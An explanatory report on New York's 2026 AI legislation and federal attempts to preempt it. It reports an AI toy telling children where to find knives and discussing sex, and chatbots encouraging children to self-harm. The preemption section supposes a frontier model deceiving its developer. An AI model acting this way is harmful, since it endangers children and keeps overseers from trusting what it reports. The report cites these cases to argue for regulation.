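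Lawmakers could start by changing the definition of the office in S8828 so that its task covers a list of named laws. They would then have to decide who pays, and could charge chatbot operators and social media platforms a fee like the one for frontier developers. However, a flat share that OpenAI could easily afford could ruin a chatbot start-up with six employees.

They would also have to decide what stays confidential. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that exemption wouldn't cover a company's answers about its pricing algorithm or a parent's complaint about a chatbot. For those, DIGIT would have to rely on the records law's general exceptions for trade secrets and personal privacy.

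The hardest decision would be whether DIGIT should enforce the other laws too. Its staff could fine a company after a hearing instead of suing, which would be quicker and cheaper in simple cases, such as a missing notice beside a price. But DIGIT and James could then interpret the same law differently. If they disagreed about whether a general-purpose assistant counts as a companion, its developer wouldn't know which interpretation to follow.

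It would be better to leave enforcement with James and require DIGIT to give technical help to any state or local agency that asks. That would let its scarce experts help with all of these laws without creating a second prosecutor. Legislation would still be needed to fund the work, because the state can't bill frontier developers for tests of grocery prices.

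## What became of the rest of the January agenda?

Of the five main technology proposals that Hochul announced alongside DIGIT, lawmakers enacted only the protections for children on social media and gaming platforms. In May 2026 they cut the other four from the budget: rules on data brokers, labels for AI-generated content, election deepfakes and false voting information. The legislature passed a separate bill on labels in June, but it's unclear whether Hochul has signed it.

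In July, Hochul ordered a year-long pause on building large data centers. In the autumn, she signed laws restricting chatbots for children and banning toys with AI chatbots for five years.

### What survived the budget

Hochul put the five proposals into two budget bills, S9008 and S9005. New York divides such bills into lettered parts by subject. When negotiators drop a part from S9008, the next version keeps the letter but replaces the text with "intentionally omitted". The New York State Legislature's *S. 9008--C A. 10008--C* (2026) does this for the parts on data brokers and AI labels. For S9005, the summary in LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026) skips the letters of both election proposals.

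| January proposal | Budget part | Result in May | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data broker registration and deletion requests | S9008, Part AA | Dropped | A broader privacy bill failed in June |
| Labels on AI-generated content | S9008, Part X | Dropped | A separate bill passed both houses in June |
| Ban on false voting information | S9005, Part R | Dropped | No known replacement |
| Ban on election deepfakes | S9005, Part S | Dropped | No known replacement |
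| Safer online platforms for children | S9008, Part Y | Enacted | Hochul signed a separate law on chatbots in October |

Lawmakers finished the budget on May 27, 57 days late, after Hochul and legislative leaders argued privately over policy for months, according to City & State's *Here’s what’s in the FY 27 New York state budget* (2026). They gave no known public explanation for dropping the four proposals. The main disputes included car insurance and the state's climate law, so Hochul may have given up the technology measures to get more of what she wanted elsewhere.

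### Data brokers

Hochul wrote in January that major data brokers collect more than 10,000 pieces of information per person. They sell mostly to marketers and financial institutions, but scammers and predatory lenders have bought the data too.

The most useful part of her plan was the central deletion request, which would have reached every registered broker at once. Suppose 500 brokers held someone's data and each deletion request took ten minutes:

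500 × 10 minutes = 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours

Few people would spend two working weeks on this, and most couldn't name more than a handful of brokers. Californians have been able to file a single deletion request through a central state website since January 2026. Brokers there must check for new requests at least every 45 days, because otherwise they could delete a person's data and buy it again a week later.

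Brokers argue that banks use their data to confirm customers' identities and detect fraud. That is a good reason to exempt some data from deletion, as Hochul's plan did by covering only "certain categories", but not to let brokers operate without registering.

BillTrack50 shows that a spring version of the budget bill still contained the plan, under the name "data broker accountability act". After lawmakers dropped it, the remaining chance to make brokers register in 2026 was Senator Kristen Gonzalez's broader New York Privacy Act. Her bill would also have let people see, correct and delete the personal data companies hold about them, and required consent before companies used sensitive data such as health records. The Attorney General would have enforced it. The bill did not pass both houses, according to the lobbying firm O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026).

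New York therefore still has no register of data brokers, and most adults have no right under state law to make a broker delete their data.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Hochul's labeling plan would have added a "Digital Content Provenance Act" to the general business law, according to the Business Council of New York State's *FY 2027 One House Budget Summary* (2026). The act would have required companies that offer AI systems for creating content to include provenance data with everything those systems produced or modified.

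The most widely used method comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that publishes a common standard. For an image, it works roughly like this:

1. The AI tool writes a short record of which system made the image, when, and whether it created the whole image or edited an existing one.
2. The tool calculates a hash, a string of characters that depends on the image's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
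3. The company signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key.
4. The tool stores the signed record inside the image file.
5. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If both match, the record really came from that company and nobody has changed the image since.

The record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so the new file has no record. Many websites shrink uploaded images and discard the extra data to save space. Someone who wants to deceive people can also delete the record in a few seconds with free software.

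Companies can add an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that often survives a screenshot, although heavy editing can destroy it. They can also keep a database of images their systems have made, so that a website can look up a copy that has lost its record.

Gounardes and Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, had their own bill on the subject, the Stop Deepfakes Act. The Senate passed it by 60 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 141 to 0, O'Donnell Solutions reports. State agencies would have duties under the bill, and large platforms would have to preserve provenance data and show it to users, which matters because few people would open a file to look for it.

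Lawmakers probably did not oppose labels in May, since they voted for them almost unanimously in June. They may have preferred their own version to the governor's.

One objection is that labels can mislead people about real photographs. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had marked their pictures "Made with AI" after they made small corrections with software, and Meta changed the wording. A label that distinguishes an invented scene from a retouched one would be much more useful. Another objection is that a detailed record could identify the person who made an image and put an anonymous critic of a government at risk. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring information about the tool but not its user.

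### Deepfakes and false information before elections

The deepfake ban would have applied to fake images, audio and video of people who hadn't consented. A candidate could still have used an AI-generated version of their own voice, for example to speak to voters in Spanish, but couldn't have released a fake video of an opponent taking a bribe. If the ban had covered the 90 days before an election, as Hochul suggested in her speech, it would have started on August 5 for the November 3 election.

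Free-speech groups oppose such bans because they can also cover satire. California passed one in 2024, and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down the next year. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argues that existing laws on defamation and fraud already deal with the worst cases.

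Lawsuits under those laws are slow, though. A candidate who wins a defamation case two years after losing an election gets money but still doesn't hold the office. A narrower ban might cover only realistic fakes published to deceive voters, with a clear exception for parody. Judges would still have to decide within days what counts as parody.

Hochul's separate ban on false voting information was easier to defend. It dealt with facts people can check, such as the date of an election. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the US Supreme Court indicated that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about how to vote.

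New York can already punish some of this conduct. Since 2022, the state's voting rights act has prohibited deceptive communications that interfere with voting. Attorney General Letitia James sued over the 2020 robocall that Hochul cited in January, and the two men behind it agreed in 2024 to pay up to $1.25 million. Losing this proposal probably matters less than losing the rules on data brokers, which have no real substitute.

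### Children on social media and gaming platforms

Lawmakers kept only one of the five proposals, the Safe by Design Act. Hochul's January version combined age checks on gaming platforms with the privacy, messaging and payment controls she had announced for children's accounts.

A 12-year-old's game account, for example, would hide the child's location by default. The child could still play with friends, but an adult who wasn't on the child's friends list would have trouble sending a message.

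According to a New York State Assembly summary of the bill from the spring, the act lets the Attorney General write rules. If the final text does the same, families may have to wait, as they have for the SAFE for Kids Act since 2024.

Age checks are the part that industry and civil liberties groups dislike most. NetChoice, a trade association for large online companies, has sued several states over laws that require them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that adults have to give up their anonymity too, since a platform can't identify the children without checking everyone. Some platforms estimate age from a photograph of the user's face, which avoids collecting identity documents but makes mistakes. If a system mistook 3% of adults for children, a game with 500,000 adult players in New York would wrongly restrict:

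500,000 × 0.03 = 15,000 adults

Those players would have to prove their age another way, probably with an identity document. That would do fairly little harm if the platform deletes the document at once, but much more if it keeps thousands of documents and hackers break in.

### The October law on children's chatbots

Hochul's January plan would have restricted chatbots built into social media. The law she signed on October 28, which the legislature passed in June as A10379/S9051, also covers separate companion apps. When the bill passed, MultiState reported that it would require companies to find out whether a user is a minor before offering certain companion features.

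A New York law bars companies from offering users under 18 a chatbot that pretends to be human, builds emotional dependency, encourages self-harm or has sexually explicit conversations, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The ban also covers chatbots that pretend to be a friend, Yanes (2026) reported in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. The Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 for a violation, and a public website will take complaints.

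New York's new law bans a chatbot from telling a child how much it misses them. Under the older companion law, a chatbot could do this as long as it also reminded the child every three hours that it wasn't human.

Some of these features are easier to identify than others. Sexual content is fairly clear, but a tutoring program that remembers a student's name, praises good work and asks about last week's test might also make the student attached to it. A cautious company could block teenagers altogether. Character.AI, a popular companion service, stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s in November 2025, well before New York required any such restriction. Some teenagers will lose a tool they found helpful, but the evidence that chatbots have encouraged vulnerable children to harm themselves is serious enough to justify that loss.

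Hochul also signed a law to improve the security of internet-connected baby monitors, Holt (2026) reported in *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*.

### The ban on AI chatbot toys

The toy ban wasn't in the January book. Hochul signed it on November 24 at a toy store in Harlem, according to *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (King, 2026). For five years, nobody may make, distribute or sell toys with built-in AI chatbots in New York. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026) reports that the Attorney General can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The law takes effect on February 22, 2027, 90 days after the signing, so shops could still sell the toys for Christmas.

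A shop that kept one banned toy on its shelves for 30 days could owe:

30 × $15,000 = $450,000

This is 15 times what DIGIT can charge an AI laboratory for failing to register for the same period.

Hochul said some of the toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). Her office cited a consumer group's tests of toys for children aged 3 to 12. In tests the consumer group U.S. PIRG published in 2025, a talking teddy bear told researchers where to find matches and knives, and discussed sex in detail. More than 155 child safety advocates and experts had also asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys, Bot Mutiny reported.

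The ban covers dolls, robots and stuffed animals that use the internet to hold conversations, so a doll that only plays recorded phrases should remain legal. It's less clear whether the ban would cover a toy that ran a small AI model offline on its own chip. Such a toy could be just as unpredictable, and it would be harder to fix after a sale because the maker couldn't update it remotely.

A temporary ban is reasonable. A less drastic law could have required makers to test their toys and limit what they talk about, but even the largest AI companies can't fully prevent their chatbots from giving bad responses, and a four-year-old can't recognize bad advice. A task force will also study how the toys affect children's development, and lawmakers can end the ban early if it finds that well-designed toys are safe.

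### The pause on data centers

In January, Hochul promised to make data centers "pay their fair share" of energy costs but didn't propose halting their construction. By July, she had ordered a year-long halt to the construction of large ones.

The legislature had passed its own one-year pause in June, in a bill by Gonzalez and Assemblymember Didi Barrett. It covers data centers with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts, about as much power as 16,000 average American homes use. O'Donnell Solutions reports that the bill exempts some projects already under construction, and that lawmakers tried to balance environmental concerns against those of construction unions.

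Hochul's order gave supporters of the bill much of what they wanted, but it is less secure than a statute because a governor can withdraw it at any time without the legislature. In October, Gonzalez was still pressing Hochul to sign the bill.

A pause gives New York time to work out who should pay for new power lines and how much water the data centers will use. It probably won't slow AI development much, because companies can build in Pennsylvania or Texas instead. New York would then lose the construction jobs and tax revenue. But the effects on electricity bills are local, and the state has good reason to address them before approving buildings that will operate for decades.

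### Bills that Hochul still had to decide on

The legislature passed several other AI bills in June. Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto them, and could also ask for chapter amendments, as she did with the RAISE Act.

The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, which is 42 senators and 100 Assembly members. It last did so in 2006. The June votes show which bills had enough support:

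| Bill | What it would do | Senate vote | Assembly vote | Enough to override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Deepfakes Act | Require provenance data on AI-generated content | 60–1 | 141–0 | Yes |
| AI Training Data Transparency Act | Make developers disclose the sources of their training data | 53–7 | 137–1 | Yes |
| FAIR News Act | Make news organizations disclose their use of generative AI | 53–7 | 131–1 | Yes |
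| Data center bill | Pause large data centers for a year | 44–16 | 102–39 | Yes |
| One Fair Price Act | Ban shops from using personal data to set individual prices | 39–21 | 100–42 | No |
| Bill on AI and hiring | Make larger employers report how AI affects jobs | 38–22 | 102–38 | No |

Hochul vetoed at least one AI bill before she signed the toy ban, according to *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (Willard and Campbell, 2026). It's unclear which bill she vetoed, or what she has decided about each of the six bills in the table.

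Shops must now display a notice, but the One Fair Price Act would ban the practice outright, while still allowing genuine discounts and loyalty programs. O'Donnell Solutions expected industry to seek changes, including an exemption for financial services.

The FAIR News Act would require clear disclaimers on news that is substantially or wholly the work of AI, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. Readers would benefit from knowing when AI produced the news, but courts are wary of laws that tell newspapers what to print. A publisher might also disagree with the state about how much AI help is "substantial".

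### Gonzalez's case for going further

In an October opinion article, *New York still needs more AI regulation*, Gonzalez argued that the state was still doing too little and urged Hochul to sign the chatbot and data center bills (Gonzalez, 2026). She had also testified to the New York City Council about the dangers of AI and visited data centers around the state, as she discussed in an interview, *Kristen Gonzalez and the fight to regulate AI* (Lisa, 2026).

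Hochul signed the chatbot bill two weeks after the article appeared. But Gonzalez's broadest proposals had already failed in June. Besides the Privacy Act, she sponsored the Senate version of the New York AI Act, which would cover systems that make important decisions about housing, jobs, loans, health care, education or legal services. The bill would require companies to allow human review, hire outside auditors and report to DFS.

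If a landlord's software rejects a tenant because it has learned to treat people from certain neighborhoods as risky, none of the AI laws Hochul signed in the autumn would help that tenant. Discrimination law might, but the tenant may never find out that software made the decision, let alone why. An audit could reveal the pattern before the software had rejected thousands of people.

The cost would fall on many more businesses than the RAISE Act covers. A small landlord who pays $40 a month for screening software can't afford an auditor, so lawmakers would do better to put most of the duties on the company that sells the software. Gonzalez would have to reintroduce both of her bills in January.

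## What has the federal government done to stop state AI laws?

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws, but no known federal action has blocked the RAISE Act or cost New York any money. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold some grants from states that have them. The Justice Department has backed two lawsuits against other states, but most of the other agencies missed their deadlines. Congress has considered several proposals to override state AI laws but has passed none.

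The White House has begun reviewing the most powerful models before their release, which is stronger oversight than anything in New York's law.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order closely resembled a draft that leaked in November, according to Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI.

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) is an executive order, so it instructs federal agencies but can't repeal state laws. It objects that state AI laws create 50 sets of rules that are especially hard on start-ups, that some push models towards biased or false answers, and that some regulate conduct outside the state. The only state law it names is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and it doesn't mention New York.

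The order gave out six main tasks:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws, including any that the task force should look at.
- Commerce also had 90 days to announce that states with onerous laws couldn't receive part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their own grants.
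- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Two of Trump's advisers had to recommend legislation to Congress.

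The FCC's task is the most relevant to New York, because the RAISE Act consists mainly of reporting and disclosure duties. The FTC's statement would probably have little effect on the act, which doesn't regulate models' outputs. Commerce's review might or might not affect it. Commerce has to identify laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and a company could argue that New York's does.

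The order also exempts some state laws, but only from the advisers' recommendations to Congress. The advisers may not propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The task force could still challenge New York's ban on AI chatbot toys, for example, although that would be an awkward case for the administration to bring.

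Those three subjects cover much of what New York did in 2026, including its laws on children's chatbots and its pause on data centers. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* argues that federal pressure may have helped shift states toward child safety, data centers and consumer protection. That is hard to show for New York, which had its own reasons for those measures and also enacted the final RAISE Act, a law well outside the exemptions.

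### The Justice Department's cases

The Attorney General created the task force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline, in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force is not known to have sued any state. The department has instead supported lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

xAI sued over Colorado's law on April 9. Fifteen days later, the department asked the court to let it join the case as a party. According to the Justice Department, the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it makes companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while allowing some discrimination intended to promote diversity. This was apparently the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case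 Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department didn't respond when asked whether the case was part of the task force's work, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

In August, the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making the government a party to the case.

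Neither case has much to do with the RAISE Act, which doesn't ban any kind of image or require companies to prevent disparities between groups. But the cases suggest how a federal challenge to New York might begin. A large developer could sue the state over the cost of complying with its disclosure requirements, and the department could join within weeks.

The department also has a newer AI task force, whose announced job is to pursue misuse of AI, not state laws. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and works with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, Dille (2026) reported in November in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

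### The threat to federal money

The broadband money comes from the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program. About half is going towards building networks, according to S&P Global. Trump's order threatens only the other half, known as non-deployment funds.

New York's total allocation under the program is about $665 million. If its money splits in the same way as the national total, the amount at risk would be:

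$665 million ÷ 2 = about $332 million

That is roughly 32 times DIGIT's $10.4 million budget, so the threat could influence a state even if no agency carried it out. It doesn't seem to have stopped New York. Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, after the deadline for the funding notice had passed with no notice issued.

The federal agency that runs the program said on March 6 that it needed more time to study the comments it had received, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). By April 24, Commerce had published neither its review nor the notice, and the FTC had not published its statement, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Commerce still had not published either document as of June 22, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which found that only the Justice Department had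 met its deadline. It's unclear whether Commerce has published them since.

| Task | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
| Review of state laws | March 11, 2026 | Not published by June 22 |
| Notice on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Not published by June 22 |
| FTC statement | March 11, 2026 | Not published by April 24 |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after Commerce identifies onerous laws | Not due until Commerce acts |
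| Recommendation to Congress | None | White House framework published on March 20 |

Commerce's delay holds up other parts of the order too. The FCC's 90 days don't begin until Commerce identifies the onerous laws, and a state can't lose its broadband money over a law that Commerce hasn't identified.

Other federal agencies could act sooner. The order tells them to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce an AI law that conflicts with federal policy. A three-year research grant on those terms might require New York to leave the RAISE Act unenforced until the grant ended. Hochul might not be able to make that promise without Attorney General Letitia James.

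### Attempts in Congress

Congress can override state laws much more directly than the president can. Republicans came closest to doing so in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York's legislature had passed the original RAISE Act less than three weeks earlier.

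Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders planned to put the preemption language in the annual defense bill, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption*. The final bill didn't include it, and Trump signed his executive order instead.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations for a federal AI law. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) explains that the recommendations did not change any law. The proposed law would let states keep general laws against fraud, protections for children, and control over where companies put AI infrastructure. But it would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House considers "inherently interstate", according to the National Law Review. Under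 such a law, New York's chatbot rules for children would have a good chance of surviving, but the RAISE Act would not.

The next proposals came from both parties and would override state rules while setting federal ones. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of New York, California and Illinois, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, and the federal AI center in charge could receive $100 million a year, nearly ten times DIGIT's budget.

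The override would have expired after three years to make Congress revisit the subject. If the draft had become law on January 1, 2027, New York could have resumed enforcing its own rules in January 2030, though DIGIT might have lost most of its staff by then. One safety group objected that the plan did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

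Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised proposal, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with two more members from each party. It borrows New York's computing threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk, but it is stricter in several ways:

| | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years |
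| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Reportable, with no mention of injury |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty for most violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to suspend a dangerous model | None | Commerce Secretary, for up to 90 days at a time |

A company with $300 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would have to write a safety framework under the federal bill but not under New York's law. If it broke that framework for 30 days, it could owe up to $30 million.

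In return, the bill would prevent states, including New York, from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If "new" means only duties that states adopt later, the RAISE Act would survive and the bill would block much of its proposed successor, the RAISE Act 2.0. But the summary lists the RAISE Act among the laws the clause is meant to cover, so the sponsors probably intend to displace it.

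On that reading, the bill would reduce DIGIT's role much more than James's. She could opt in to receive companies' reports and sue over violations, but DIGIT would have little left to do because companies would register with a new Commerce official and send their incident reports there.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no later action. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and promised to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

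Senators have their own proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had earlier released a broader draft covering children's safety, platforms' liability and intellectual property, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. None of these proposals has become law.

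### What the November elections change

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats won by Democrats, with a few races still undecided. The firm expects hearings and subpoenas about how federal agencies have dealt with AI.

After the election, a simple ban on state AI laws has very little chance, since Republicans couldn't pass one even when they controlled both houses. But Congress could still override state laws with Democratic support. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors are Democrats, and one of them, Scott Peters of California, praised its "clear, uniform" standards as an alternative to separate state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Democrats can now ask for stricter federal rules in return for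 overriding state laws, or refuse to override them at all.

They will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. On WilmerHale's count, Democrats would be short by:

- 60 − 55 = 5 senators to end a filibuster
- 67 − 55 = 12 senators to override a veto
- 290 − 256 = 34 House members to override a veto.

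Trump could therefore veto a bill that set strict federal rules and kept state ones, and Democrats could block a bill that set weak federal rules and overrode state ones. That deadlock would leave New York's law in force. The new Congress meets two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, so only the outgoing Congress could override the act before companies have to comply.

### Federal review of new models

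On June 2, 2026, Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of powerful models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says national security agencies would build a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer could then ask whether its unreleased model was capable enough to qualify for the program. If it was, the developer could give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days.

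The order states that it doesn't authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets the order as a victory for people who want AI to develop quickly.

Within weeks, however, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of US companies at the government's request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also describes it as licensing in practice.

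On the day Trump signed the order, the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed its voluntary approach in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), but warned that it could turn into gatekeeping that favors established companies. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this has happened. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still hadn't published its framework for the reviews as of October, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

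The administration can reconcile some of this with its objections to state laws by arguing that hacking tools are a matter of national security and that one federal review is simpler for companies than several state ones. It has a harder time calling its own approach light, because a federal order to withdraw a model stops the company from selling it, while a company that writes a safety framework for New York can keep selling its model.

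The June order might help federal officials stop a dangerous release, but it doesn't replace New York's rules for informing the public about risks. A federal reviewer might test a model in secret for 30 days and find that it was good at hacking. The developer would still have to publish a summary of its own risk assessments under the RAISE Act, which also covers biological weapons and loss of control.

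### Hochul's dispute with the White House

In September, Hochul called Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", Spangler reported. The White House replied with its usual objection to a "patchwork" of state laws. Hochul's spokesperson answered that the governor would "use every tool at her disposal" to protect New Yorkers.

The White House has a reasonable case against state AI laws in general. States enacted 145 of them in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, according to figures S&P Global cites. A small company selling hiring software in 20 states might have to follow several definitions of discrimination and pay a lawyer to compare them.

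That case is weaker against the RAISE Act. Trump's order cites the burden on start-ups, but the act imposes few duties on them and closely follows California's law. A better objection is that New York officials, whom voters in other states didn't elect, could influence how companies release models across the country.

Hochul's charge is fair in one respect, since no federal law requires AI companies to publish safety frameworks or report critical safety incidents, and the administration has shown little interest in one. Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected new AI laws in September (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). Five days earlier, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general had urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked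 AI*).

But in June the administration restricted some of the country's most powerful models, a step New York has no power to take. Instead of alleging "abdication," Hochul could more accurately have complained that federal oversight is secret and depends on the judgment of a few officials, who could relax it at any time without telling the public.

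## Would New York's law survive a challenge in court?

Most of the RAISE Act would probably survive. No court is known to have ruled on it, but recent New York decisions have mostly favored laws that require companies to disclose facts about their own products. The act's weakest points are its exemption for New York universities, its ban on misleading statements, and its required summaries of risks from internal use. The rest of the act could stand even if New York lost on all three. A new federal statute is a bigger threat because it could override the whole act.

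Appeals in a federal challenge would go to the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The law firm DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be "prime targets" for the administration.

### Why an executive order can't cancel a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution itself, federal statutes and treaties override state law, but the clause doesn't include executive orders. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) explains that overriding a state law ordinarily takes an act of Congress or a court's finding that the law conflicts with valid federal law. President Trump can tell the Justice Department to sue New York, but the department still needs a legal ground for the suit. The essay says the president likewise can't add conditions to grants that Congress hasn't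 authorized.

The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had directed state courts to follow an international court's ruling on Mexican nationals convicted of crimes. The Supreme Court held that Texas didn't have to obey, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given the president that power.

The administration's best reply is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring insurers to publish information about Holocaust-era policies because it interfered with agreements the president had made with Germany and other countries. The Justice Department could argue that New York's law similarly interferes with competition against China. But Trump's order isn't an agreement with another country, and a general wish to win a technological race is much further from the president's traditional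 powers than settling wartime claims.

### Could a federal statute or regulation override it?

Congress can override state law by saying so in a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. The Great American AI Act, the House draft from June, would have temporarily barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A clause like that would almost certainly preempt New York's framework requirement. The state could argue that the clause doesn't cover the reports companies publish when they release a model, because those concern deployment and not development. No such statute exists, so an express preemption claim would fail for now.

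Congress can also regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law, which is called field preemption. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for immigrants who failed to carry federal registration papers, because Congress had set up a complete registration system. A company might argue that export controls and the White House's reviews of new models now fill the field of frontier AI. But the reviews are officially voluntary, and no statute sets general safety rules for developing AI models, so a court would have difficulty finding that Congress has occupied the field.

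Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. S8828 avoids many direct conflicts by letting companies redact published documents to comply with federal law or protect national security. The New York State Senate's text of the bill has no matching exception for incident reports. If a frontier model deceived its developer during classified work, and federal law prohibited the company from telling anyone without a security clearance, the company couldn't lawfully send DIGIT the details. Federal law would override New York's reporting requirement in that case, but not for ordinary incidents.

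Federal regulations can override state law too, but only if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject. That limit would apply to the disclosure standard that the FCC is to consider under Trump's order. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld New York's requirement that internet providers offer cheap plans to poor households, holding that the FCC couldn't exclude states from an area it had no power to regulate. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, which doesn't include training a model. New York would therefore have a strong argument against an FCC rule overriding the RAISE Act, unless Congress gave the commission new powers.

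### The option to follow a federal rule instead

New York's lawmakers planned for a federal incident-reporting system. Section 1422, subdivisions 8 to 10, lets a developer meet the state's incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard:

1. DIGIT finds a federal law, regulation or guidance document intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Its reporting rules must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's.
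2. DIGIT adopts a regulation designating that document.
3. A developer tells DIGIT that it intends to follow the federal standard.
4. When an incident occurs, the developer reports to the federal authorities and sends DIGIT a copy at the same time.
5. If the federal standard stops meeting New York's conditions, DIGIT must withdraw the designation.

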